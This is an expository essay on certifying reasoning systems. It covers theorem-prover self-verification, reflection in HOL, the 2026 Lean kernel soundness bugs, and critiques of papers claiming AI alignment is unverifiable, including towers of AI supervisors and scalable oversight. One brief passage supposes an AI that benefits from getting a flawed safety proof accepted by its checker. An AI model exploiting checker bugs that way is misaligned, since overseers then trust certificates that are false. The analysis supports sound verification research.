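There may also be something between a proof and a test. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies arguments that reach a best guess by deduction and remain open to correction. For example, mathematicians estimate how many pairs of primes differ by two by treating "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent until someone points out a connection. Such estimates are far easier to find than proofs, but they can be badly wrong. The same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by one, until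 someone notices that one number in each pair is even.

Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes a set of such arguments and returns an estimate, as a proof checker takes a proof and returns a verdict. They list six properties it should have and know of no program that has them all. They also expect a valid new argument to sometimes make an estimate worse. Others could inspect the reason for trusting a successor approved on this basis, but any later argument might overturn that reason, so risk would still add up over a thousand modifications.

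## A theorem prover certified by a stronger logic

Researchers have used a stronger formal system to certify one kind of software, the theorem prover, which checks mathematical proofs and helps people write them. A theorem prover reasons in a fixed formal system, so we can state exactly what it means for its reasoning to be sound.

In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), John Harrison took up the question for his own prover. HOL Light implements higher-order logic, or HOL, whose variables can stand for functions and sets as well as individual objects. Only about 400 lines of its code, called the kernel, can create a theorem. The rest of the program has to call the kernel to create one, so a mistake elsewhere may make a proof fail but should not yield a false theorem. Harrison wanted to prove that the logic is consistent and that the kernel implements it correctly.

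He had practical reasons. Earlier provers in the HOL family had lax rules for defining constants and code that confused two variables of the same name. At least once, someone announced that a prover had solved an open problem, but the solution depended on a bug.

By Gödel's second theorem, HOL cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Harrison proved two neighbouring results instead:

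- HOL with an added axiom, which he calls I, proves that HOL is consistent.
- Ordinary HOL proves the consistency of a weaker HOL that lacks the axiom of infinity, the axiom that there are infinitely many individuals.

Both proofs build a model by assigning a set to every type of object in the logic, so that all the axioms are true and the rules lead only from truths to truths. A contradiction is false in the model, so nobody can derive one. HOL has a type of individuals, a type of sets of individuals, a type of sets of those sets, and so on. If there are infinitely many individuals, each level is a larger infinity than the one before, and HOL cannot prove that any set is big enough to hold all the levels. Axiom I posits a set that is big enough, because it is larger than the set of natural numbers and larger than the collection of all subsets of any smaller set. Ordinary set theory proves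 that such a set exists, so Harrison sees nothing dubious in the axiom. Without the axiom of infinity, the model needs only one individual. Every type is then finite, and any infinite set is big enough to hold them all.

Harrison transcribed the kernel's functions into HOL almost line by line, but he left out the rules for defining new constants and types. He also assumed that the programming language works as intended, although he knew that it lets a program alter text after creating it, which weakens the barrier around the kernel. In *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, Kumar, Arthan and colleagues later covered the rules for definitions and proved the soundness of a working kernel written in CakeML, a programming language designed for verified software.

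### Provable inside, true outside

Someone who wants to act on a prover's theorems needs them to be true, and consistency alone doesn't guarantee that. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (2015), Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar obtained a reflection principle for HOL, "if P is provable, then P", inside HOL4, a working prover.

HOL4 users can describe HOL itself as a mathematical object, with formulas as data and "provable" as a relation defined on them. Fallenstein and Kumar call the logic described this way inner HOL, and the logic they use to reason about it outer HOL. The two have the same axioms and rules, but in outer HOL, a theorem of inner HOL is only a string of symbols that satisfies the "provable" relation. Two results are needed to infer from this that the theorem is true.

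One is soundness, which means that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. Kumar and others had already proved this, assuming that a suitable universe of sets exists. The other is a match in meaning between outer and inner HOL. If outer HOL has a predicate Safe, there must be a model in which the inner symbol "Safe" stands for a faithful copy of that predicate. Otherwise "Safe" could be true in the model without the actual system being safe. Most of the work went into this match, for which Fallenstein and Kumar wrote about 1,800 lines of code that take a statement, build a suitable model and prove that the meanings agree. MIRI's *New paper*, which announced the work, reports that the main difficulties came from symbols that apply to objects of any type, and that these difficulties were not obvious from the earlier theory.

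The certification assumes that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. A cardinal measures the size of a set. A strongly inaccessible one is larger than the set of natural numbers, and the usual ways of building bigger sets from smaller ones cannot reach it. Collecting all the subsets of a smaller set gives another smaller set, and so does merging smaller sets, as long as there are fewer of them than the cardinal. The sets below such a cardinal therefore form a universe in which all the axioms of ZFC hold. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that such a cardinal exists, because it would then have proved its own consistency. Fallenstein and Kumar say that the assumption is stronger than a model of HOL requires, but they chose it because set theorists have long studied it.

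Their reflection theorem for a statement P is that if there is a strongly inaccessible cardinal larger than the type of individuals, and inner HOL proves P, then P is true. In their toy definition, Safe(t, v) means that v is not t + 1. "Safe(t, 0) for every t" is true, since 0 does not come after any number. "Safe(t, 1) for every t" is false, since t might be 0. Their code produces a reflection theorem for both statements. For the false one, the theorem amounts to a guarantee, given such a cardinal, that inner HOL does not prove the statement. By Löb's theorem, HOL alone cannot prove this kind of instance.

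### The self-replacing operating system

Fallenstein and Kumar apply the theorem to an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. They consider two rules for accepting an update.

Under the cautious rule, each update must come with a proof that it is safe until the next replacement. Its replacement mechanism, including the proof checker, must also be textually identical to the old one, so the designers need to establish just once that the checker accepts only valid proofs and that the conclusions of valid proofs are true.

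The liberal rule also lets an update change the replacement mechanism, provided that a proof shows the whole new version to be safe. A single reflection theorem is no longer enough, because it assumes an inaccessible cardinal in outer HOL but covers only proofs that use the ordinary axioms of HOL. If an update can itself accept further updates, its safety proof must use a reflection theorem, and therefore must also assume an inaccessible cardinal.

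Assuming more inaccessible cardinals in the outer logic makes this possible. If there are two inaccessible cardinals, the sets below the larger one form a universe that contains the smaller one. In that universe "there is an inaccessible cardinal" is true, so the conclusions of proofs that assume it are true there too. In general, assuming n + 1 inaccessible cardinals in the outer logic justifies the conclusions of proofs that assume n in the inner logic.

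With a fixed n, this would give a finite number of generations, like the descending systems T5 to T0. Fallenstein and Kumar avoid the countdown by leaving the number as a variable. Let L(t) mean that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, and let Safe(t, v) now mean that version v, and whatever versions it leads to, behave safely through t updates. The system installs v only if it receives a proof in inner HOL that, for every t, L(t) implies Safe(t, v). The argument that the original version, v0, is safe then runs as follows:

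1. The designers verify Safe(0, v0) directly. It concerns only how v0 behaves before any update.
2. Safe(t + 1, v0) holds if Safe(t, v) holds for every v that v0 could install.
3. For any such v, inner HOL proves that L(t) implies Safe(t, v), whatever t is.
4. By the reflection theorem, if L(t + 1) is true, then Safe(t, v) is true.
5. So L(t + 1) implies Safe(t + 1, v0). Together with step 1, this means that L(t) implies Safe(t, v0) for every t.

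Step 5 has exactly the form that v0 requires of its updates. Reflection uses up one cardinal, but installing an update leaves one fewer update to cover, so the two cancel. Whoever writes an update can therefore repeat the argument for the next version, and the versions can continue indefinitely without loss of strength.

Anyone who concludes that the file is safe forever still has to assume, without proof, that L(t) holds for every t, and no proof attached to an update can remove that assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that it holds in a model built in ZFC with a Mahlo cardinal, an inaccessible cardinal so large that it has as many inaccessible cardinals below it as it has members. Assuming a Mahlo cardinal is much more than the argument needs, though set theorists commonly work with them.

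Fallenstein and Kumar did not build the operating system. They implemented the reflection theorems and left a self-modifying system for later work.

### Milawa, Candle, Rocq and Lean

Milawa, a prover by Jared Davis, lets users replace the entire proof checker without assuming large cardinals. To do so, they must prove that everything the new checker accepts was already provable under the old checker's rules. This is a claim about translating the text of one proof into another. For example, if the new checker simplifies a formula in one step, the proof shows how to expand that step into a sequence of old ones.

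Milawa faces the same problem as Weaver's machine. When the new checker accepts P, Milawa has established only that an old-style proof of P exists, and by Löb's theorem its logic cannot generally infer P from that. Milawa accepts P anyway because its designers allowed it to. This is safe if what the logic proves about its own proofs is true, but the users' proofs about the new checker do not show that. Magnus Myreen and Davis used a separate prover, HOL4, to prove Milawa sound down to the machine code that runs it.

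Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a looser condition for a future prover, requiring only that anything the new checker accepts be true. A new version could then prove more than the old one, but approving it would require assumptions like the ones about cardinals. Harrison (1995), in *Metatheory and Reflection in Theorem Proving*, doubted that provers need to approve replacements at all. If every new proof procedure has to break its work down into the kernel's rules, users can add procedures without verifying them, because a faulty one will fail to produce a theorem rather than produce a false one. He found no case where reflection was needed to make a technique feasible, though it sometimes saved a lot of time.

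Candle is a version of HOL Light in CakeML. Its developers proved in HOL4 that its theorems are true, again down to the machine code. They assume that a certain universe of sets exists, which HOL4 cannot prove, and that the hardware behaves as their model describes. For Rocq, formerly called Coq, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues verified a checker for the core of the logic in Rocq itself. They had to take as an axiom that all well-formed computations in the logic end, because a proof of this would imply the logic's consistency, which the logic cannot prove if it is consistent.

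Mario Carneiro showed that the logic of Lean, a prover many mathematicians now use, is consistent if ZFC remains consistent when one adds any finite number of inaccessible cardinals. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, explain why this does not settle whether to believe a Lean theorem. Adding "ZFC is inconsistent" to ZFC gives a system that is consistent if ZFC is, yet nobody should believe everything it proves. Their example is a hypothetical Lean proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Lean's consistency would not guarantee that this is true, because consistency guarantees only those theorems which say that something never happens, and this one says that there is always a larger pair. Bresolin and Mamino therefore prove that Lean and ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals prove the same statements about numbers and sets of numbers. A mathematician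 who believes what that set theory proves about numbers can then believe the Lean proof too.

This result covers Lean's logic but not its code. *Lean4Lean* (2024) presents a second checker for Lean, written in Lean so that its developers can prove things about it. They had made only partial progress on proving it correct. According to the paper, nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean 3's kernel, but extending the kernel for Lean 4 introduced some.

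### What the stronger logic buys

Harrison's proof from HOL plus I cannot settle a doubt about whether HOL is consistent. If HOL is inconsistent, so is HOL plus I, which would then prove anything, including that HOL is consistent.

Harrison's proof is much more useful against errors in the program. His main worry was the code for renaming variables. For example, a function might take a truth value called x and return a different variable, also called x, whose type is still open. This function ignores its input. If the user sets the open type to "truth value" and the program does no renaming, the two variables become one, and the function returns its input instead. This error can lead to a contradiction. HOL Light avoids it with rather complicated code, and one of the hardest lemmas in Harrison's verification shows that this code preserves the meaning of what it changes. If the renaming had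 been wrong, he could not have proved the lemma by valid steps.

Almost all the known implementation bugs in HOL provers involved renaming, and they led to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. Ordinary HOL's proof for its weaker version, which lacks that axiom, therefore covers them, so most of the practical reassurance came from the result that needed no stronger logic. Harrison used HOL Light to verify itself, rather than a separate program, because it was the prover he knew best.

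One objection is that a bug in HOL Light might have produced the proof that HOL Light has no bugs. Harrison replies that a bug nobody had met elsewhere was unlikely to turn up in this particular proof. He adds that HOL Light's proofs can be exported and checked in Isabelle/HOL, a prover with a similar logic but quite different code. This second answer relies on the independence of the code, since Isabelle/HOL's logic is no stronger. The first relies on the assumption that nobody was looking for the bug, which is reasonable for Harrison's own proof but not for one by an AI that gains from having it accepted.

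In 2026 people used AI to look for such bugs in Lean. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to find a kernel bug that allowed a malicious program running alongside the kernel to get any statement accepted. Such a program could already cheat in more direct ways, and the bug did not affect the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from possibly dishonest authors. According to the release notes of 28 July, the developers fixed another bug that did defeat that tool. Ramana Kumar, the co-author of the 2015 work on reflection, found it. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean approving an absurdly short proof of the theorem because of a fault in a text-handling function outside the kernel.

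None of these bugs concerned Lean's axioms, so believing in inaccessible cardinals did not protect against them. Lean's overview of June 2026 lists several independent kernels and argues that disagreement between them reveals bugs that a single kernel would miss. One of them, nanoda, did not share the bug that Kumar found, but it had an unrelated one, and Kumar wrote a single false proof that got past both programs. According to *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a fix for the nanoda bug had appeared a week before Kiran Gopinathan reported the one in Lean, so up-to-date copies of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Lean4Lean, whose developers were trying to verify it, had the same bug as the official kernel. A completed verification should have exposed the missing check, and showing that the code follows Lean's rules would not have required a logic stronger than Lean's.

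### The regress of certifiers

HOL plus axiom I must itself be consistent for its proof of HOL's consistency to be worth trusting. ZFC proves that HOL plus I is consistent, ZFC with one inaccessible cardinal proves that ZFC is consistent, and ZFC with two proves that ZFC with one is consistent. Each proof relies on a stronger system, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the chain cannot end in a consistent system that proves its own consistency. In practice people stop at axioms they accept for other reasons, such as long use without a contradiction or a picture of what sets are. An AI could accept the same axioms for the same reasons, so the regress alone gives an outside certifier no advantage.

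Alan Turing in 1939 and Solomon Feferman in 1962 studied what happens when the chain continues past every finite stage. They started with a system such as PA, repeatedly added the reflection principle or a consistency statement for what they had so far, and at certain points combined all the earlier systems into one. Feferman showed that such progressions prove every true statement of arithmetic. Fallenstein and Kumar caution that this result, which appears to get round incompleteness, holds only in a rather technical sense.

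Turing's earlier result for universal statements shows the catch. Take a statement that every number has some property. Combining the earlier systems into a limit system requires a program that lists them. Turing's program checks the property for the numbers up to n before it lists the n-th system. If it finds no exception, it lists the ordinary systems in order. If it finds one, it instead lists the system that comes after the limit, which has the axiom "the limit system is consistent".

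That later system proves the original statement. If there were an exception, the limit system would contain the axiom that the limit system is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem it would be inconsistent. But the later system has an axiom saying that the limit system is consistent, so there is no exception. This argument does not depend on what the property is, and it works even when the statement is false. In that case the program describes a circle of inconsistent systems instead of a rising sequence. Trusting the proof therefore requires already knowing that the program never finds an exception, which is what the proof was meant to show. A tower of certifiers built this way contains all the answers about arithmetic, but picking out the right tower requires having those answers already.

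### Weak systems that vouch for themselves

Dan Willard avoided the regress by weakening arithmetic. His systems have subtraction and division as operations but treat multiplication as a relation between three numbers. They can prove that 3 times 4 is 12, but not that every two numbers have a product. Willard then added an axiom that amounts to "this system, including this axiom, is consistent". In a system like PA such an axiom produces a contradiction, but Willard proved that his systems remain consistent with it.

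The exceptions are fragile. In *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), Willard notes that two of them fail if one adds the assumption that any two numbers have a product. The exceptions also depend on what counts as a proof. Willard uses semantic tableaux, which test a statement by breaking its negation into parts and looking for contradictions. In *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2020), he finds that the meaning of the axiom "I am consistent" changes fundamentally if "A or not A" is a logical axiom rather than a derived theorem.

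This loss is serious for software verification. A system that cannot prove that n times n exists for every n also cannot prove that a program taking n times n steps on input n finishes for every n. Willard's systems can add more true universal statements as axioms, but someone must first establish that those statements are true.

They also provide little self-certification in the ordinary sense. Because consistency is an axiom, the "proof" of it is one line long, and an inconsistent system could contain the same line. We have reason to believe these systems are consistent because of Willard's own argument, which uses ordinary arithmetic, so here too the certification comes from a stronger system.

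The forum post *Trivial Mathematics as a Path Forward* nevertheless proposes Willard's approach for AI. It suggests that the part of an AI that makes decisions could use a weak system that proves its own consistency, while the part that reasons uses a more powerful one. A small decision-making component is a sensible idea, and the gate in front of file F is an example. But the gate is safe because of what its few lines do, and a consistency proof wouldn't establish that, since a consistent decision rule can still lead the AI to overwrite the file.

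### Artemov's selector

Artemov keeps PA at full strength and changes what counts as a proof of consistency. He replaces the single formula Con(PA) with an infinite list of statements, one for each text that might be a derivation of a contradiction, and gives a function that provably produces a proof of each. The function first finds the maximum complexity of the formulas in a given derivation. PA cannot define truth for all its formulas, but it can define truth for formulas up to any fixed complexity. The function then uses the truth definition for that complexity to build a proof, line by line, that every formula in the derivation is true. Since 0 = 1 is not true, the derivation does not end in it.

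One objection is that a much simpler function would do. On a mailing list in 2019, the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck considered a notion of consistency on which a system need only prove, for each text, that the text is not a derivation of a contradiction. A weak part of PA proves that every system with basic arithmetic has this property, including PA plus the axiom 0 = 1. Artemov (2019) replied in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* that this was a misunderstanding, since he had mentioned the notion only to contrast it with his own proposal.

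*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) precisely distinguishes the function in the earlier argument about g from a proper selector. That function works even for an inconsistent system. A proper selector picks out the finitely many axioms that the derivation used and relies on a proof that those axioms are consistent. Grobner shows that this works for ZF, the usual set theory without the axiom of choice, as well as for PA. Some of this was already known. In *Forward*, an early reply to Artemov, a mailing-list contributor recalled that for each finite set of ZF's axioms, ZF has a separate proof that the set has a model.

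Artemov agrees that the formal result does not distinguish a proper selector from a trivial one. The reader has to judge whether the informal argument behind it is genuine. He answers that Gödel's approach needs a similar judgement, because somebody has to decide that Con(PA) expresses consistency and that Rosser's contrived version does not. This is a fair reply about definitions, but it is less help to someone using a proof checker on a certificate from an untrusted AI, because the checker would also accept the trivial certificate from an inconsistent system.

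PA proves that, for every x, the function yields a proof that x does not derive a contradiction. To move within PA from this list of proofs to the general claim that no x derives a contradiction, one would have to assume that whatever they prove is true, which again requires the reflection principle. Artemov doesn't take this step, since for him the list already expresses consistency. His critics can reply that PA with such lists as provable claims is no longer PA as logicians normally understand it. The survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) credits Artemov with vindicating Hilbert's programme to some extent, but Grobner holds that the significance of selectors does not lie in challenging Gödel's theorem.

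A result by Elijah Gadsby shows how close Artemov's construction comes to certification by a stronger system. If all the selector's proofs needed only a fixed finite set of PA's axioms, PA would prove Con(PA), which Gödel's theorem rules out. The selector's proofs must therefore use more and more of PA's axioms as the derivations become more complex. PA checks each derivation with a part of itself stronger than the part the derivation used, and it needs no outside certifier because it contains an endless series of stronger parts.

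Gadsby (2025), in *Properties of Selector Proofs*, finds that PA can even certify some slightly stronger systems in this way. But Artemov reports in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) that Kurahashi and Sinclaire independently noticed that PA has no selector proof of consistency for PA plus Con(PA). An agent that reasons in PA could use a selector to check for contradictions in its own derivations, or in those of a successor of the same strength, but not in those of a certifier that had added Con(PA) to its axioms.

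## Published proofs that alignment cannot be verified

Most AI systems don't reason in a fixed logic that their designers can write down, as a theorem prover does, so theorems about what a logic can prove about itself apply to them only loosely. Several papers claim more broadly that nobody can verify the alignment of a sufficiently capable AI, however it works. Most of these papers start from theorems about programs rather than theorems about axioms. Their implications for a designer depend on whether the theorem concerns all programs or one, whether it limits an outside verifier as much as the AI itself, and whether the published conclusion follows from the proof.

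*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) credits Roman Yampolskiy with introducing the term "unverifiability" in 2017. Yampolskiy used it broadly and informally to mean that proofs, software and the behaviour of intelligent agents cannot be fully verified. He also described a "verifier regress", the problem of who verifies the verifier. Neither idea counts against self-verification in particular, since the regress starts with an outside verifier.

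In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued from the theory of computation that superintelligence cannot be contained. Arguments of this type usually take any program M and build a second program that simulates M harmlessly, then does something harmful if M ever halts. The second program is harmful exactly when M halts, so a test that could tell whether any given program is harmful could also tell whether any given program halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general test for halting exists. Every proposed test for harm therefore fails on some program, but not necessarily on the one system that a company wants to contain.

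### Systems that halt, made of proven parts

Melo and colleagues rely on this distinction in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They accept that, by Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, so they propose building only systems that always halt and that consist of parts already proved aligned.

Requiring programs to halt achieves less than the title suggests, because even for programs that always halt, no algorithm can decide in every case whether they ever misbehave. Given any program M, one can write another that takes a number n, runs M for n steps, and misbehaves if M has stopped by then. The new program halts on every input, but it misbehaves on some input exactly when M halts, and no algorithm can decide whether M halts for every M. Halting does help when the number of possible inputs is also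 finite, because a verifier can then try them all.

Building a system from proven components achieves more, provided the proven property still holds when they are combined. Suppose one component renames files, and another writes to any file not named F. Neither ever writes to a file named F. But if the first renames F to G and the second then writes to G, the original contents of F are lost. The designers therefore need a property that still holds when the components are combined, and a proof that it does.

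Agarwal's *No Certificate for Alignment* (2026) examines what one can learn from samples of a system's behaviour when the range of inputs is open-ended. According to Gumbau Mezquita, Agarwal finds a frontier along which strengthening one kind of guarantee weakens another. Limits on sampling apply equally to an outside auditor and an AI checking itself, but someone who can read the program and reason about it has more evidence than samples alone.

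Rice's theorem, too, limits an outside certifying program as much as it limits the AI. Human regulators are not programs, but nobody has shown that people can solve every case of a problem when no program can.

### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite machines

Rice's theorem may not rule out verifying real computers, because they have finitely many states and exhaustive search can in principle determine what such a machine will do. Gumbau Mezquita concedes this for any one fixed finite system. But he argues against Melo and colleagues that an AI that modifies itself may end up in any of infinitely many finite configurations, so a guarantee would have to cover all of them.

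Here he relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list exactly those first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, and it can describe a computer's memory at each moment of a run.

This proof also uses the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a sentence that describes a completed run of M as a grid of times and memory cells, in which the first row holds the starting state, each later row follows from the previous one by M's rules, and some row holds the halting state. Some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when M halts, so its negation is true in every finite structure exactly when M never halts. If an algorithm could list all the sentences that are true in every finite structure, one could run it alongside M and wait for either M to stop or the negation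 to appear on the list, which would solve the halting problem.

This theorem is about all sentences, but Gumbau Mezquita applies it as if it were about the one sentence that says a particular AI is safe. The proof about the gate in front of file F takes one paragraph and works for every planner and every disk size, so it covers infinitely many finite configurations. The AI and an outside verifier would find it equally difficult.

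He also argues that checking a single finite system can take too much computation. His example is chess, which has about 10^44 positions, far too many for any monitor to search. But a verifier can often avoid the search. A bishop moves only diagonally, so it always stays on squares of the same colour, and we can know this holds in all 10^44 positions without examining them. Other questions, such as who wins with perfect play, may have no such shortcut.

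Gumbau Mezquita turns these limits into a "trilemma" in which no verifier can be at once sound (never approving an unsafe system), complete (approving every safe one) and tractable (finishing in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem). He notes that the argument about running time applies to worst-case specifications, not all of them. The practical answer is to give up completeness. A verifier that approves only a few safe systems is not dangerous, and a designer needs only one system that passes.

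### Whether the next version stays safe

A certificate for today's version of an AI may not hold after the AI rewrites itself. Gumbau Mezquita models rewriting as a fixed rule that turns every program into a successor. He assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on the original's behaviour, not on how its code is written, and that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He also assumes that a program that never produces output is unsafe, and that its successor is unsafe too.

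He then proves that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program and its successor have the same status, both safe or both unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to this new property, which depends only on a program's behaviour and holds for some programs but not others.

From this he concludes that, even when we know the present version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. This does not follow, and his own example of such a rule is a counterexample. In it, "safe" means "halts on every input", and the rule replaces each program with one that behaves like the original on input 0 and runs forever on every other input. Every successor is therefore unsafe, so an algorithm that always answers "no" is always correct. The undecidable part is whether the present version is safe, which the conclusion takes as known.

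The conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose "safe" means "halts on input 0", and each successor does on input 0 what the original does on input 1. A program that halts on input 0 may or may not halt on input 1, and no algorithm can determine which for every such program. So no algorithm can predict, for every safe program, whether its successor is safe. This limit applies to judging all programs, and a developer may still be able to prove what a particular program does on input 1.

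Gumbau Mezquita goes further and claims that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. He calls this the safety–generality dichotomy. An AI that may replace its planner any number of times, but may not touch the gate, is a counterexample. Its behaviour can keep changing while the original proof still covers it. Later in the paper he acknowledges that his theorem does not apply if designers restrict the permitted modifications and accept some loss of capacity for self-improvement. In this example the AI loses only the ability to alter a few lines of code and overwrite one file.

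### A tower of supervisors

One alternative to restricting an AI is to have a second AI supervise it, a third supervise the second, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that no such chain, however long, can unconditionally certify the first AI's alignment. He presents this as an objection to scalable oversight, the attempt to have weaker or comparable systems oversee stronger ones, for example through debates between AI systems.

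In his model, every supervisor is itself a general AI that modifies itself. His earlier theorem shows that no algorithm can decide whether such a supervisor will still supervise correctly after it next modifies itself. Adding another supervisor above it raises the same question about the new supervisor. If the hierarchy is finite, nothing supervises its top member, and if it is infinite, the question remains undecidable at every level.

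This argument against outside certification, at least by other AIs, has two gaps. First, the earlier theorem shows that no algorithm gives the right answer for all possible supervisors, but it might still be possible to certify the particular supervisor at the top. Second, the argument depends on supervisors modifying themselves. A fixed proof checker does not modify itself, and it can end the tower of supervisors at the first level. Someone still has to establish that the checker is correct, but it will not change while they do.

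Gumbau Mezquita excludes simple supervisors because he thinks that anything weaker than the AI will miss some of its misbehaviour. He proves this for verifiers that test the AI on finitely many inputs at a time and approve it whenever it behaves correctly on all of them. For any such verifier, he constructs a series of programs that behave correctly on the inputs in the current test set and incorrectly on all others. The verifier approves every program in the series, although all of them are unsafe.

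The construction is sound, and it shows that passing any number of tests cannot by itself rule out such programs. It does not show that they are likely, since each one has to match a test set chosen in advance. Gumbau Mezquita wrongly extends the result to all verifiers, arguing that a verifier has to finish in finite time and can therefore inspect only a finite part of the AI's behaviour. A proof checker also finishes in finite time, but it reads the program and a proof about it, and a proof by induction can cover infinitely many inputs in a finite text.

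### Spivack's self-certifier

Theorems about self-reference seem better suited to showing that an AI is worse placed than an outsider to verify its alignment. In *Research Abstracts*, the internet entrepreneur Nova Spivack summarises one that he calls a second incompleteness theorem for self-certifying learners. He publishes this work on his own website, with proofs checked by the proof assistant Lean.

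Spivack's theorem states that no procedure in a class at some level of computing strength can decide, correctly for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given non-trivial property. The proof needs two premises. The first, which Spivack calls anti-decider closure, roughly means that the class also contains procedures that act on a decider's verdicts by doing the opposite. The second is that suitable transformations of programs have a fixed point, which is a program that behaves the same way as its transformed version.

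In an argument of this type, we suppose that some procedure decides whether programs are safe. We then define a transformation that turns every program the procedure calls safe into a fixed unsafe program, and every program it calls unsafe into a fixed safe one. The fixed-point premise implies that some program behaves like its own transformed version. That program behaves like the unsafe one if the procedure calls it safe, and like the safe one if the procedure calls it unsafe, so the procedure is wrong in both cases.

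For ordinary computer programs, Spivack's argument yields Rice's theorem, which says that no computable procedure decides any such property. This holds whether the procedure runs inside the AI or in a regulator's office. He also notes that complete verifiers can exist where the fixed-point premise fails.

The Lean proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but it can't show that the definitions fit a real AI. Spivack reads Lean-checked theorems in other papers in the series as refuting the idea that we live in a simulation, and that reading also depends on whether the definitions fit what they are meant to describe.

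Spivack's popular account, *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, draws conclusions that his theorems do not support. He writes that no version in a chain of self-improving AIs can guarantee that the next one is aligned. But his theorem about upgrades rules out a procedure that judges every possible upgrade correctly, and each version has to justify only the upgrade it adopts. He also writes that the self-certification theorem does not limit external verification. This conflicts with his result about computable procedures and with his summary of a later paper, in which the barrier applies again when one treats a whole society of verifiers as a single system.

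His strongest argument for outside verifiers is a theorem about diversity. A group of verifiers can certify more cases than any one of its members only if the members cover different cases. This is true and nearly obvious, since ten copies of one verifier approve the same cases as one copy. But the theorem doesn't require the verifiers to be outside the AI, which could run several different ones itself, and an outside auditor who uses the same tests as the developer adds no coverage.

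### What people can prove about a system they trust

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, find a difference between a system and the people outside it. They consider an AI system that examines programs and either reports whether they halt on every input or answers "don't know". They call the system accurate if it never gives a wrong answer, trusted if some group of people assume it is accurate, and human-level if it can solve every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can be all three.

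The proof constructs a program, G, that A cannot judge. G takes as input a program P and a text T, and does the following:

1. It checks whether T is a genuine step-by-step record of A examining P and reporting that P always halts.
2. If T is not such a record, G stops.
3. If T is such a record, G runs P on the input (P, T) and returns an answer that differs from P's.

Anyone who assumes that A is accurate can prove that G always halts, because G runs P only when A has correctly reported that P halts. But A can never report that G always halts. If it did, there would be a record T of the report, and on the input (G, T), G would have to return an answer different from its own.

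This theorem applies to each accurate system separately, so the objection that Rice's theorem concerns all programs does not defeat it. The conclusion follows from the definitions, but these are strict, because a single contrived program is enough to stop A from counting as human-level.

The people know something that A cannot report only because they have an extra premise, that A is accurate. The short proof shows only that if A is accurate, then G halts, and a machine could find that proof too. A is like a formal system that cannot prove its own reflection principle. Panigrahy and Sharan point out that giving A the missing knowledge creates a new system with its own version of G. A certifier that is a program also has its own version of G. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human mathematicians can see truths that no machine can.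 Critics of that argument reply that people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound either.

Panigrahy and Sharan assume that A is trusted, whether that trust rests on proof, experience or a mistake, so their theorem does not show whether A deserves it. The result is an odd basis for pessimism about verification. It assumes an accurate verifier and describes what that verifier cannot do, and A's failure is safe because it gives no wrong answer about G.

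Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to the question of whether a program ever enters a harmful state, as long as A never enters one itself. A version also holds for finite problems. If A runs for slightly fewer than T steps, there is a program on which A must answer "don't know", even though a short proof from A's accuracy shows that the program does not halt within T steps. The difficulty remains when A is allowed small errors. If A always finishes and states probabilities that are right to within 0.25, there is a program that provably halts with a probability of at least 0.99 but on which A always abstains.

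### A braking rule and an invalid step

Another group of arguments uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. A million repetitions of the digit 7 have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A million random digits almost certainly have high complexity, because no program much shorter than the digits themselves can print them. In 1974 Gregory Chaitin showed that, for any large enough n, a sound formal system cannot prove that any particular text has complexity greater than n, even though nearly all long texts do.

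Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, applies this to safety rules. He encodes a single AI decision as a text x containing the situation, the AI's output and the rule it must obey. He then proves that for any sound formal system T and any large enough n, T proves no statement of the form "x complies with the rule, and the complexity of x is above n".

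His proof is correct. Suppose T proves such a statement for some large n. A short program could go through T's proofs in order, stop at the first one that proves such a statement for that n, and print the x it mentions. The program's length is a fixed amount plus the roughly log n digits needed to write down n. So x has a description much shorter than n, but T, which is sound, has proved that it does not.

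Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant decisions above a given complexity, but this step is invalid. T cannot prove the combined statement that x complies with the rule and exceeds that complexity, because by Chaitin's theorem it cannot prove the part about complexity. This does not show whether T can prove that x complies. The combined statement would be just as unprovable if "x complies with the rule" were replaced with "x is a text", although every x is obviously a text.

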